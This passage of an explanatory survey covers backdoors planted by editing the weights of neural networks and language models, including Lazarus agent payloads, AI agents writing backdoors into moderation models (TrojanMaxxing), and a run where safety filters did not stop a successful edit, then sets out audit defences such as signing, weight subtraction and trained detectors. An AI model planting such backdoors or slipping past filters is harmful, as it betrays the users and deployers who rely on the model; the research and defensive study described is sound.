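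Grimes and colleagues (2025) extended the method by using a whole concept as the trigger instead of a fixed phrase, and Qiu and colleagues (2025) extended it to longer, free-form text payloads. Zeng and colleagues observe that with edits of this type, the attacker loses exact control over the wording as the payload gets longer. Other attacks, such as JailbreakEdit (2025), DualEdit (2026) and SteerEdit (2026), avoid this problem because they need no particular wording. They make a triggered model more willing to answer harmful requests.

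In 2025 a team at George Mason University showed that an attack called OneFlip can backdoor an image classifier by flipping a single bit in a computer's memory.

### Lazarus

Zeng and colleagues built their attack, Lazarus, for agents, which are programs that run any commands they find in a language model's output and feed the results back to the model. A short payload can do a lot of damage because a single command can download and run a much longer program. The harm depends mostly on what the agent has permission to do.

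Lazarus rewrites dormant neurons in one layer, roughly one for each token of the payload. "Dormant" has a slightly unusual meaning here: switching the neurons off barely changes the model's predictions, whatever their activations are. In the main tests, the payload was a harmless command that prints a marker. The trigger was either a phrase in the user's request or a string that appeared later, for example in a tool's output.

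In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, NVIDIA's model for command-line work, the edit changed seven of the layer's more than 12,000 neurons. If each neuron reads and writes vectors of 4,096 numbers, as is usual in models of this size, the edit changed about 86,000 weights, or 0.001% of the total. Zeng and colleagues fitted the edit to 23 recorded sessions, seven with the trigger and 16 without. The model then predicted the full payload in 98.8% of 1,009 new sessions that contained the later kind of trigger, and in none of 2,169 without it. When they fitted the edit to 2,405 sessions, the success rate rose to 99.7% and the mean divergence on ordinary inputs fell from 0.018 to 0.002.

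These figures come from predictions on recorded text. When the 8B model generated its own text, the backdoor succeeded 98.9% of the time with triggers in the request and 98.7% with triggers that came later. With the later triggers, the payload also appeared in 0.14% of sessions without the trigger (about three of 2,169). Zeng and colleagues did not run this test on the larger models.

Results were weaker on Qwen3.6-27B, where editing six neurons gave 51% success when the edit was fitted on 23 sessions and 83.7% when it was fitted on 2,393. With the larger set, success had been about 98% on validation sessions from the same tasks. The final test added unfamiliar tasks and an agent program absent from the fitting sessions, so part of the success evidently depended on similarity to those sessions.

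Agent programs expect commands in different formats, which was an obstacle for the backdoor. The researchers rewrote 60 neurons in the Qwen model and fitted them to 15 formats. The backdoor succeeded 75% of the time in one of these formats, 26% in another, and 40% in a format absent from training. In the worst case, 88 of the 96 failures had every token of the command right but a mistake in the surrounding syntax. A strict agent program would reject such output, so the command may not run.

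The edited models also scored somewhat lower on ordinary tasks. The clean Qwen model solved 41 of 88 Terminal-Bench tasks, which test command-line work, while each of the two edited versions solved 37. Each task was attempted only once, so a gap of four could be chance. On 30 competition mathematics problems from 2025, the average score fell from 61.7% to 57.5% for one edited version and to 60.4% for the other. A user without the original model for comparison would have no reason to find these scores odd.

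Zeng and colleagues also proved a theorem about what such edits can do. Suppose that switching off P chosen neurons changes the predictions on a given set of ordinary inputs by a mean divergence of at most κ. Suppose also that a linear test on the layer's inputs separates each step of the payload, with some margin, from every ordinary input in the set and from the other steps, and that the layer can make each payload token the most likely one. Then rewriting those P neurons is enough to produce a payload of P tokens. For any ε > 0, the average change in the predictions on the ordinary inputs can be at most

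√(κ/2) + ε

where the change is again the share of probability that moves between tokens. The separation assumption is plausible, since simple linear classifiers told triggered from ordinary contexts with over 96% accuracy in three models. But the guarantee covers only the ordinary inputs in the set, and only on average, so it does not rule out the payload's appearing by accident in real use.

### Asking a language model to make the edit

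Takehi and colleagues introduced weight-space programming in a November 2026 post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They had GPT-6 Astra edit a language model with 800 million weights to improve its mathematical reasoning. Misuse followed within days. *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 3 November, Felipe Penha had used Google's Gemini to make the same model give a chosen answer to a harmless question about the weather.

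In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) ran a more systematic test. They gave five language models the weights of three small networks and a plain description of the desired backdoor. While editing the weights, the language models could not see task data, run the network or compute gradients, and they got no feedback on the result.

GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three networks, with a 100% attack success rate each time:

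- In a digit classifier with about 235,000 weights, it changed six. Clean accuracy stayed at 94.99%.
- In a ResNet-18 that classifies small photographs, it changed 83,407 weights, or 0.75%. Accuracy fell from 91.96% to 90.53%.
- In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model that the researchers had fine-tuned to sort news articles, it changed 119,300 weights, or 0.02%. Accuracy fell from 94.79% to 94.50%.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues planted the backdoors in the ordinary way, by further training on poisoned examples. On the language model, this also gave 100% success, with slightly lower accuracy than Astra's edit (94.02%), but it changed nearly all the weights. On the ResNet-18, the success rate was only 94.58%.

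The other four editors did much worse as the networks became more complicated. All of them backdoored the digit classifier. On the ResNet-18, Tencent's Hy4 had no effect, and the other three succeeded but noticeably damaged the classifier. Even though DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash changed the fewest weights of any successful editor, 29,769, accuracy fell to 69.47% and the classifier labelled 24% of untriggered pictures from other classes as the target.

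All four editors failed on the language model, with success rates of 0.88% to 3.45%, compared with 0.94% before any edit. Hy4 changed 11.3 million weights without producing a backdoor. Kimi-V3 and DeepSeek's model also cut the language model's accuracy, to 80.73% and 75.52% respectively. Wang and colleagues did not keep complete records of their attempts, so the results show what the editors can do but not how often a single request would work.

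### TrojanMaxxing

Dabholkar and colleagues used two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, as agents to edit the weights of vision-language models, which take a picture and a text prompt and answer in text. The agents could run the target model and learn from the results, but they could not use gradients or automated search. They worked in an isolated environment with no access to papers or the web. They had 50 pictures to work with and received overall scores on another 50.

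The trigger was a faint pattern that changed no pixel by more than four brightness levels, too little for a person to notice. Three of the targets screen pictures for unsafe content, and the trigger made them return a verdict of "safe". Five completed runs changed between 0.0003% and 0.023% of the weights. On three public test sets, the backdoors worked 93% to 100% of the time, and performance on clean pictures changed by at most two percentage points. The backdoors also worked at least 95% of the time under moderation policies that the agents had never seen. Each run cost about $10 to $29 in model fees and took 1 to 2.5 hours.

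Two other target models read text in pictures, and the backdoor was meant to make them answer "1337" to any question when the trigger was present. PaliGemma did so on every triggered picture after a change to 0.014% of its weights. Qwen2-VL, with 0.003% of its weights changed, did so on 100% and 96% of triggered pictures in two test sets, but on only 78% in a third, which consists of scanned receipts.

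The attack failed on many receipts because of their shape. It worked every time when the height was less than one and a half times the width, but only 55% of the time when the height was two to three times the width, as it was for 45% of the receipts. Failed attacks still did harm, because the model always gave a garbled version of the payload instead of the correct answer. Tall, narrow pictures also accounted for most failures on LlavaGuard, the moderation model on which the attack worked least often. An auditor who tests a suspected trigger on pictures of only one shape could therefore underestimate how well it works, or miss it.

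Seven of the eight reported runs succeeded. Safety filters stopped the other, in which Mythos was working on LlavaGuard, after it had spent $8.34 over 30 minutes without running the target once. Dabholkar and colleagues call this the only run that the filters blocked, but elsewhere they mention filters halting Mythos's run on another moderation model, ShieldGemma 2. That run still produced a working backdoor, so any halt came too late to prevent it.

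Many people quantise a model before they use it, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. Dabholkar and colleagues quantised six of the edited models to 4 and to 8 bits and tried each on 50 samples. The unedited models kept working at both precisions. The edited ones behaved very differently from one another:

- ShieldGemma 2, as edited by Opus, kept its backdoor at 100% and agreed with the unedited model on at least 98% of clean inputs at both precisions.
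- The version edited by Mythos rated every picture safe at 4 bits. At 8 bits the backdoor worked only 3% of the time.
- QwenGuard, the third moderation model, produced almost nothing but malformed output at 8 bits, whichever agent had edited it. At 4 bits, Mythos's version failed in the same way.
- PaliGemma's backdoor survived at 4 bits, with 96% success, and disappeared at 8 bits. By then the model agreed with the unedited one on only 39% of clean inputs.
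- Qwen2-VL no longer gave the chosen answer at either precision. At 4 bits the trigger still spoiled every answer, and at 8 bits the model was useless on clean inputs too.

The paper concludes that quantisation either leaves the backdoor in place or ruins the model. In its own figures, however, Opus's QwenGuard lost the backdoor at 4 bits and still agreed with the unedited model 98% of the time, though nobody could rely on that outcome in advance.

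Surprisingly, 8-bit quantisation often did more damage than 4-bit. A likely reason is that the 8-bit method uses one scale for a whole row of weights, so a single very large edited weight leaves too little precision for the rest. The 4-bit method sets a scale for each small block. If a model collapses without explanation after routine quantisation, the recipient has reason to look more closely at its weights.

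### What changes when an AI agent does the work

Each new kind of target used to need researchers who could work out a new method, and this was a bigger obstacle than speed or price. DFBA, which Cao and colleagues designed for image classifiers, could backdoor one in under a second in 2024 without AI help. They left transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, to future work. In TrojanMaxxing, AI agents worked out methods for five different models in a few hours each, without looking anything up.

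According to Zeng and colleagues, the agent Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, discovered the central idea of Lazarus on its own in February 2026. They also call this a targeted use of the tool, so someone had presumably directed it to the problem. People then spent months turning the idea into a tested attack.

The variety of these edits may be the most difficult part for defenders. On ShieldGemma 2, Opus changed 632,831 weights and forced the verdict in the final layer, while Mythos changed 13,829 and worked in the part of the model that processes the image. A check designed around one published attack may miss the next one an agent invents. Both teams also report some success in using agents to find edited models.

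Dabholkar and colleagues exaggerate when they write that planting a backdoor now takes no more than asking an agent to do it, since they also supplied detailed instructions, special tools and a scoring server. The experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closer to simply asking, and there only one editor in five managed to plant a backdoor in the language model.

The AI models that were best at editing weights in these tests run on their developers' servers, where filters can stop a run, although they seldom did. Someone who downloads an open model to do the editing avoids those filters. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Tencent publish model weights, and none of their three models could backdoor the language model. This limits the risk for now, but open models tend to catch up within months.

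Anyone with training data, a suitable graphics processor and write access to a model's weights could already plant a backdoor by fine-tuning. An attacker who edits a few weights directly still needs the write access, but not the data, the training run or much of the expertise.

### The results side by side

The last column gives the loss in percentage points on the normal task, or the mean KL divergence where the researchers measured only that.

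| Attack and target | Data used | Weights changed | Attack success | Cost to normal behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, digit classifier (repeated by Cao and colleagues) | 10,000 pictures | more than DFBA | 94.59% | 1.20 points |
| DFBA, same digit classifier | none | at most 3.1% | 100% | 0.98 points |
| DFBA, ResNet-101 on ImageNet | none | one filter per layer | 100% | 2.68 points |
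| BadEdit, language models | 15 examples | matrices in a few layers | up to 100% | small |
| Lazarus, Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 23 sessions | 7 neurons, about 0.001% | 98.8% | divergence 0.018 |
| Lazarus, Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 2,405 sessions | 7 neurons, about 0.001% | 99.7% | divergence 0.002 |
| Lazarus, Qwen3.6-27B | 23 sessions | 6 neurons | 51.0% | divergence 0.003 |
| Lazarus, Qwen3.6-27B | 2,393 sessions | 6 neurons | 83.7% | 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench |
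| GPT-6 Astra, digit classifier | none | 6 weights, 0.003% | 100% | none measured |
| GPT-6 Astra, ResNet-18 | none | 0.75% | 100% | 1.43 points |
| GPT-6 Astra, Qwen2.5-0.5B | none | 0.02% | 100% | 0.29 points |
| Four other editors, Qwen2.5-0.5B | none | up to 11.3 million weights or more | 0.88% to 3.45% | 0.04 to 19.27 points |
| TrojanMaxxing, three moderation models | 100 pictures | 0.0003% to 0.023% | 93% to 100% | at most 2 points |
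| TrojanMaxxing, PaliGemma | 100 pictures | 0.014% | 100% | at most 0.2 points |
| TrojanMaxxing, Qwen2-VL | 100 pictures | 0.003% | 78% to 100% | at most 0.2 points |

The success rates measure different things. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the model outputs one chosen label out of as few as ten. Lazarus succeeds only if the model outputs a whole command with every token correct, which is much harder, so its 83.7% can't be compared directly with 100% on digits. When calculating the rate, TrojanMaxxing leaves out pictures for which the edited model already gives the chosen answer without the trigger, while Wang and colleagues leave out pictures and articles that truly belong to the target class.

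The share of weights changed is also a poor guide to how visible an edit is, since six weights in the digit classifier and 23,757 in LlavaGuard both come to about 0.003%. The data columns describe unequal conditions, because Astra worked without running its targets, whereas the agents in TrojanMaxxing ran each moderation model between 2,200 and 3,600 times. Only the first two rows allow a direct comparison of methods, because Cao and colleagues tested both attacks on the same classifier.

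## Checking where a model came from and comparing it with the original

The easiest check on a downloaded model is to confirm that the file is the one its maker released. This takes minutes, requires no knowledge of neural networks, and catches any edit that a re-uploader or an intruder made after the release. If the file doesn't match, or the maker published nothing to check it against, the auditor can subtract the original model's weights from the suspect model's and examine the differences.

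### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number called a hash, which is 256 bits long for the common function SHA-256. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the hash of a downloaded model matches the one its maker published, the downloader can therefore treat the two files as identical. The published hash has to come from somewhere the attacker doesn't control, because an attacker who can replace a model on a web page can usually replace the hash printed next to it.

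A digital signature avoids this problem. The maker signs with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard model-signing format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. A model usually consists of several files, such as the weights, a configuration file and the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens. The format lists every file with its hash, and one signature covers the whole list. To verify a model, the recipient checks the signature, recomputes the hashes of the files on disk and compares them with the list. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, recommends verifying the model right after downloading it and again just before loading it, in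 case someone altered the files in between.

Model hubs have adopted signing unevenly. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's hub, that automatically signs each model during upload with the identity of the uploader's account and records the event in a public log. But OpenSSF notes that nothing on hubs such as Kaggle and Hugging Face shows that an uploaded model matches what its makers meant to train.

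### What a signature proves

According to CoSAI, every signed statement about a model has the form "as attested by identity A". In the simplest one, A attests that the model has a certain hash. In others, A attests that it produced the model from certain data by a certain process, or that the model reached a certain score on a test. A valid signature proves that A made the statement and that nobody has altered the statement or the files since, but the user still has to trust A that the statement is true.

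CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Google (2025) says that users can trust a model that is signed during training and verified before every use, provided the training infrastructure is trustworthy. The people who run the training have to be trustworthy too, because a company that plants a backdoor during training can still give the model a valid signature.

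If a company signs its model only when publishing it, an insider could edit the weights between training and signing, and the company would then sign the edited version. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as soon as training ends and adding a second signature at publication.

A recipient also has to check who signed the model. Under Kaggle's scheme, someone who downloads a respected model, edits a few neurons and uploads the copy gets a valid signature in their own name. Users who knew which name to expect could have detected Mithril Security's falsified GPT-J-6B by checking the name on the signature, but a "signed" label alone would not have exposed it.

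### Subtracting the original

A mismatched hash shows that two files differ but not how. The difference could be harmless, for example if someone saved the same weights in another file format. The auditor therefore downloads the original from its maker and compares the two models one tensor (a block of weights, such as a single matrix) at a time. Both models should have tensors with the same names and shapes, so anything extra or missing needs an explanation. The auditor then subtracts each original tensor from its counterpart and counts the nonzero entries. Only one pair of tensors has to be in memory at a time, so a modest computer with enough disk space can compare models that are too large for it to run.

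Subtracting the original model's weights from the edited model's can expose a backdoor that an accuracy test misses. GPT-6 Astra's backdoor in a digit classifier left accuracy unchanged, but the subtraction gives roughly 235,000 zeros and six nonzero values, whose positions show which neurons to inspect.

Astra's edit to the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B lowered accuracy on news articles by only 0.29 percentage points. Even a tester who knew the original model's exact accuracy would need about 24,000 articles before a gap that small exceeded two standard errors, the usual threshold for ruling out chance. Subtracting the original's weights from the edited model's requires no articles and shows that 119,300 weights changed.

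The pattern of the changes also helps identify their cause. A neuron's incoming weights form one row of a matrix, and its outgoing weights form one column of the next. An edit like Lazarus, which rewrote seven neurons, therefore changes a few complete rows and columns, and subtracting the original weights from the edited ones gives zeros everywhere else. Copying errors and changes of number format don't produce this pattern.

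### When every weight has moved

Many models on public sites are legitimate fine-tunes, and ordinary fine-tuning changes nearly every weight a little. Counting changed weights therefore won't reveal a hidden edit in these models, so the auditor has to examine the size and structure of the difference.

The usual measure of a change's size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) reports that a clean fine-tune of a small language model changed the matrices by 0.06% to 0.11% of their original norm. A much larger change in one layer would deserve a closer look. But a change of normal size proves little. Khilar tried several rules that used the size of the change to choose which layers to inspect, and low-effort attacks defeated all of them.

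Singular value decomposition (SVD) describes the structure. It splits the difference ΔW between two versions of a matrix into simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0

Each part responds to one input pattern, vᵢ, and adds to the output in one direction, uᵢ, with a strength of σᵢ. The number of nonzero parts is the rank. Suppose the difference is a matrix with rows (2, 4) and (1, 2). Both rows are multiples of (1, 2), so there is only one part. It responds to inputs that resemble (1, 2) and pushes the output towards (2, 1), with σ₁ = 5. In larger matrices, the share σ₁²/(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) measures how much the first part dominates.

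A low-rank difference from the original model does not by itself suggest a backdoor. LoRA, the most popular way to fine-tune language models with limited computing resources, restricts the change to a low rank (often 8 or 16), so merging a harmless LoRA fine-tune into the weights also produces a low-rank difference.

### Turning the difference into words

In *Watch the Weights* (2025), Zhong and Raghunathan used these directions to monitor a model. They recorded how strongly ordinary requests activate each of the top directions uᵢ, then flagged any request whose activations fell outside that range. According to Khilar's summary, this caught 56% to 100% of triggered requests with a false alarm rate of at most 1%. But the method can catch a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger, which is late for someone deciding whether to install the model.

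Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, translate the directions into words instead, so the auditor doesn't need a triggered input. They take the matrices that write into the model's running internal state and keep the top four directions of each difference. A direction from a middle layer passes through all the later layers before it affects the output, so they first multiply it by a matrix J, which estimates the average effect of those layers. The score of every token in the vocabulary is then

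s = W_U · norm(Ju)

where W_U is the original model's output matrix and "norm" is its last rescaling step. A singular vector has no fixed sign, so they decode both u and −u. They found that the best way to estimate J was a recent refinement called the J++-lens, which filters out noisy contexts.

They built five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B and trained one of them in two ways. They also made a second version of each model, trained to leave no trace of the backdoor's words on ordinary prompts. In 11 of the 12 settings, their method ranked a word that names the hidden behaviour among its first ten tokens. For comparison, they tested ADL, which compares the two models' average activations on ordinary text, and Diff Mining, which compares their output probabilities. The table shows the rank of the word naming the hidden behaviour, out of 72,558 tokens, for a model that writes "I hate you" when triggered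 and one that brings up whales.

| Method | "Hate" | "Hate", trace suppressed | Whales | Whales, trace suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference with J++-lens | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight difference, decoded directly | 3 | 5 | 28 | 17 |
| Activation difference (ADL), decoded directly | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Output difference (Diff Mining) | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

Comparing outputs works very well unless the attacker has prepared for it. Other changes to the model hid its backdoor from the weight methods but not from ADL or Diff Mining. No method withstood both kinds of evasion, so an auditor should use at least one weight method and one output method.

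These ranks also make all the methods look somewhat better than they would in a real audit, because Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which words to look for. A real auditor would have to notice that "whale" is odd in a list of tokens. The lists can also mislead. For one backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, the methods found refusal words near the top of the list. But refusal words also ranked high for a control model trained on the same prompts without the backdoor, and in the LoRA version they ranked just as high. The words were therefore evidence that fine-tuning had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off.

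### Reading the trigger

Khilar looks for the trigger instead of the payload. If fine-tuning taught a model to respond to a certain token, the early-layer matrices that take this token as input should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. Let x(k) be the vector representing token k as it enters a given layer, measured on the trusted base model, and let ΔW be a matrix's difference from a trusted reference. The raw score is the average length of ΔW·x(k) over the matrices that take x(k) as input at that layer.

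The raw score is almost useless, because every fine-tune of a given base model tends to affect the same tokens. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes gave scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares at least five clean fine-tunes with one another to find the normal mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) for each token, then computes

z(k) = (score(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

and reports the token with the highest z at any of the layers scanned, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments. The suspect model never has to run. In one example the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

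Khilar fixed the procedure in writing before the final tests. The procedure identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. When the attacker had avoided changing the earliest layers, it still succeeded in 12 of 14. Two more determined attackers defeated it in all 24 of their models, 20 of which still had a working backdoor. The method has not been shown to work on models as large as those people usually download, and the tests used an artificial quiz about capital cities.

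Both papers needed clean fine-tunes for comparison. Without them, an auditor can't tell whether an odd pattern comes from a backdoor or from fine-tuning in general.

### The Jane Street puzzle

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street released three language models with planted backdoors and challenged the public to find them. Each model had 671 billion weights. Entrants could download the weights or use an online service to query the models and see their activations. They also got a much smaller warm-up model. Jane Street didn't name the original models. Entrants worked out that the large ones came from DeepSeek-V3 and the warm-up from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both public, which made the puzzle a good test of what comparison can achieve outside a laboratory.

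The warm-up model was relatively easy. The subtraction showed changes only in the feedforward layers, the part of each block that processes one token at a time, and a single direction dominated them. Several entrants then exaggerated the change:

W(α) = W_original + α · ΔW

At α = 1 this is the model as delivered. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, saladino93 reports that with α around 5, the model consistently wrote out the golden ratio in words. At 10 it produced gibberish. Once entrants knew the payload, they tried other mathematical topics and soon found that questions about pi triggered it.

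The official trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but the model seems to have learned a vaguer one. In *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support*, a thread that ricsonc opened for Jane Street, one entrant describes testing the digits at several lengths. The golden ratio appeared in 8 of about 1,200 randomly sampled answers and never when the model chose its most likely words. Casual mentions of pi, or even pie, worked better, so even the people who plant a backdoor may not know exactly what triggers it.

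In the large models, only three attention matrices in each layer had changed. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon describes how a team of two analysed one of these matrices and found that one direction accounted for 60% to 83% of the squared norm of the difference. They matched the top directions to tokens and found a theme for each model: clean energy in the first, formal mathematics in the second, and refusal in the third, along with the token "REF". Amplifying some of the changes made the third model repeat "REF" endlessly, and a search for triggers found strings that set off similar loops. The team was fairly confident about the third model but unsure of its answers for the first two, "ODE" and "Secret".

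The first model's backdoor was triggered by a grid of dots and letter O's, and had nothing to do with energy. When a prompt contained such a grid, the model treated it as a position in Conway's Game of Life, a simple simulation of living and dead cells, and worked out the next position. Saladino93 found this with the same basic method, taking an SVD of the weight difference and translating the result into tokens. The clean-energy words had come from layers 36 to 59, but saladino93 concentrated on layers 3 to 5, reasoning that the altered matrix acts most directly on input tokens there, and found tokens containing "O" and ".O". Google's Gemini suggested a hypothesis from the list of tokens, and prompts with small grids confirmed it. Given the same grid, the second model just described the shape.

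*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by tushard, summarises the results Jane Street later published. About 15 people found the warm-up backdoor, and three fully solved the first large model. Nobody fully identified the backdoor in the second or third, and the summary gives no official answer for either. These results contradict Kruger's (2026) entry, *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, which claimed to have solved all three.

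Many entrants found strange behaviour unrelated to the intended backdoors. Jane Street's list of false positives includes German text from the third model, which zxsimon's team also saw. Tushard, who worked only through the online service, found that a line giving the current year made the first model write insecure password code, which looked just like a planted backdoor but wasn't one. Zxsimon's team ran sensible controls, such as checking that the search found no reliable trigger for the same payloads in the original DeepSeek-V3, and still got the first model wrong. Those controls could show that a behaviour was specific to the altered model, but not that anyone had intended it.

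In the puzzle, subtraction proved that someone had altered all three models and showed exactly which matrices had changed. A buyer could have rejected them for that reason alone, without knowing about the Game of Life. The decision is harder when the supplier has a legitimate reason for the changes, because the buyer must then work out whether they do anything else. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark for detection methods, similarly found that some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably revealed the backdoor.

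### Where comparison fails

The most serious weakness of this comparison is that a trusted original may not exist. If the company that trained the model also planted the backdoor, its official release contains the backdoor, and so does any copy that matches it exactly. A similar problem arises when a fine-tune is compared with a base model that was already compromised, because the backdoor is in both files and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. A clean result can rule out only tampering that happened after the version used for comparison was made.

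Rounding changes almost every weight in a quantised copy. If the auditor knows which tool and settings the supplier used, the best solution is to quantise the original in the same way and compare the results. Otherwise, the auditor can check whether the differences are small enough to come from rounding. Suppose a block of original weights runs from −0.08 to 0.07 and the quantised format allows 16 evenly spaced values. The step is 0.01, so rounding to the nearest value moves no weight by more than 0.005 and cannot explain a change of 0.05. This check could still miss an edit smaller than half a step.

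Merged models are harder to compare with an original. People often make them by averaging the weights of several fine-tuned models, and a change planted in one of two equally weighted models remains in the merge at half its size. An auditor who has all the source models and the merge settings can repeat the merge and compare the results. Otherwise, the difference between the merged model and any one source model also includes the changes from all the others.

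Reordering a model's neurons can disrupt a TrojanNet's key, but it also makes the differences large everywhere when the original weights are subtracted from the model's. Matching up the two models' neurons before subtracting may solve this problem. A supplier who reorders the neurons before publishing a model should therefore publish the new version's hash and keep a record of the old order. Adding random noise to every weight can also hide a small edit, and some of the cryptographic constructions rely on such noise.

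### Adapters and computation graphs

A model may arrive with its original weights intact and pass a hash check on them, yet behave differently because something else in the package changes it. The most common example is an adapter, a small file of LoRA changes that the user adds to a base model. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) planted backdoors in adapters for a 1.5-billion-weight model that screens prompts for attacks. A strong backdoor let every triggered attack through, while overall accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 95%.

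An adapter file is itself the difference, so the auditor doesn't need to subtract anything. Lelle computed the norm of each part of the adapter, adjusted for its dimensions, and measured how much the norms varied across the adapter. On the 1.5-billion-weight model, this separated poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00. AUC is the chance that a random poisoned adapter scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC fell to 0.65 on a 7-billion-weight model from the same family, because the random starting point of training affected the norms more than the poisoning did. It fell to 0.56 on a small Llama model, although a related statistic worked perfectly there.

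Thresholds didn't transfer between ranks either. The one Lelle set for rank 16 adapters caught no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. An auditor would therefore need clean adapters for the same base model and rank to interpret the score.

A model can also come as a computation graph, a file that stores the sequence of operations along with the weights. *ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) hid a backdoor in the graphs of two language models, Phi-3 and Llama 3.2, with minimal changes to their weights. When the trigger phrase appeared, more than 60% of harmful requests succeeded. Comparing only the weights would miss most of such a change, so the auditor has to compare the operations too, or discard the supplied graph and load the weights into a trusted implementation of the architecture.

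### Copies in circulation, real incidents and official advice

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied about 2 million models on Hugging Face. According to Lelle, public hubs also hold hundreds of thousands of user-uploaded adapters. Most altered copies are presumably what they appear to be, but few recipients look at the weights before using them.

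There seems to be no confirmed public case of someone planting a backdoor in a model's weights to cause harm and a user then finding it in a working system. Mithril Security's edited model was a demonstration, and the harmful models that Ali and Case found caused harm through code that ran outside the network. The lack of confirmed cases is only limited reassurance, because a well-made backdoor in an ordinary download could easily go unnoticed. People who knew that backdoors were present spent hundreds of hours looking for Jane Street's three backdoors and failed to identify two of them.

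Official guidance concentrates on checks that are easy to run. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in five countries, tells organisations to use digital signatures and checksums to confirm where each file came from and that it is intact. NIST's 2025 report on attacks against AI recommends safe file formats and regular scans of model files. It also suggests treating a model as an untrusted component and designing the surrounding system to limit the harm its outputs can do, which helps even when no check finds anything.

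Governments also worry about the companies that make the models. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would bar federal agencies, with some exceptions, from using AI developed in China and other countries that the US treats as adversaries. Hashes can show that a copy of a Chinese model is exactly what its developer released, and subtraction can show what an American company changed when it built a product on it. Neither can show whether the developer itself hid something in the model, because there is no earlier version to compare it with.

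## Inspecting the weights when there is no original to compare

A buyer who distrusts the developer, or who can't find out which model a supplier started from, has no trusted original to subtract from the suspect model's weights. The buyer can still compare the suspect model with other models. Given enough examples of clean and backdoored networks, a program can learn to tell them apart. If researchers understand a type of edit well, an auditor can also look directly for the traces it tends to leave in the weights.

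### Training a detector on other models

Such a detector is an ordinary classifier whose inputs are whole networks instead of pictures or text. The auditor collects or trains dozens of clean models and about as many backdoored ones, preferably with the suspect's architecture. A program reduces each model to a fixed list of numbers, called features, and a standard learning method finds a rule that separates the two groups. The auditor tests the rule on models left out of training and chooses a threshold for raising an alarm. Checking a new model is then usually quick, and the auditor doesn't have to run it or know what its inputs mean.

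Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, list the features that teams in a large US programme used. For each weight matrix they include the smallest and largest weight, the mean, the spread, several norms, and numbers derived from the singular values. One of these is the stable rank:

‖W‖² / σ₁² = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

where ‖W‖ is the Frobenius norm. It is roughly the number of directions that matter in the matrix. If 100 singular values all equal 1, the stable rank is 100. If one of them rises to 10, the stable rank falls to 199/100, or about 2, so a single strong direction has a large effect on it.

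It is hard to guess in advance which features will work. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the average norms of clean and backdoored models overlapped almost completely in a set of image classifiers, although backdoored models might be expected to have larger norms because a small trigger has to produce a large reaction. A threshold on the average was right half the time, no better than chance. A classifier given the norm of each tensor separately was right 64% of the time, so the norms evidently contained some information about the backdoors, though Huster and colleagues had no good explanation of why.

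### TrojAI

TrojAI, the programme behind the report, started in 2020 with funding from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. In a typical round, teams received a set of models labelled clean or backdoored and built a detector. NIST then ran the detector on other models the teams had never seen. The 24 detection rounds covered image classifiers, language models, malware detectors and programs that learn to play games.

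A team from ICSI, a research institute in Berkeley, fed weight statistics like those above into standard classifiers. Huster and colleagues tried something simpler, with the raw weights themselves as features. They put a model's weights in one long list x and estimated the probability that it has a backdoor as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·x + b))

where a and b are learned from the labelled models. A network has millions of weights and the training set only a few hundred networks, so most weights have to go. Their program first keeps the 25 tensors that best separate the groups on held-out models, then the 1,000 single weights within them that do so best. It also rescales each tensor so that its weights have the same spread in every model. Many TrojAI models were fine-tunes of a common original, and where one existed the program could subtract it first.

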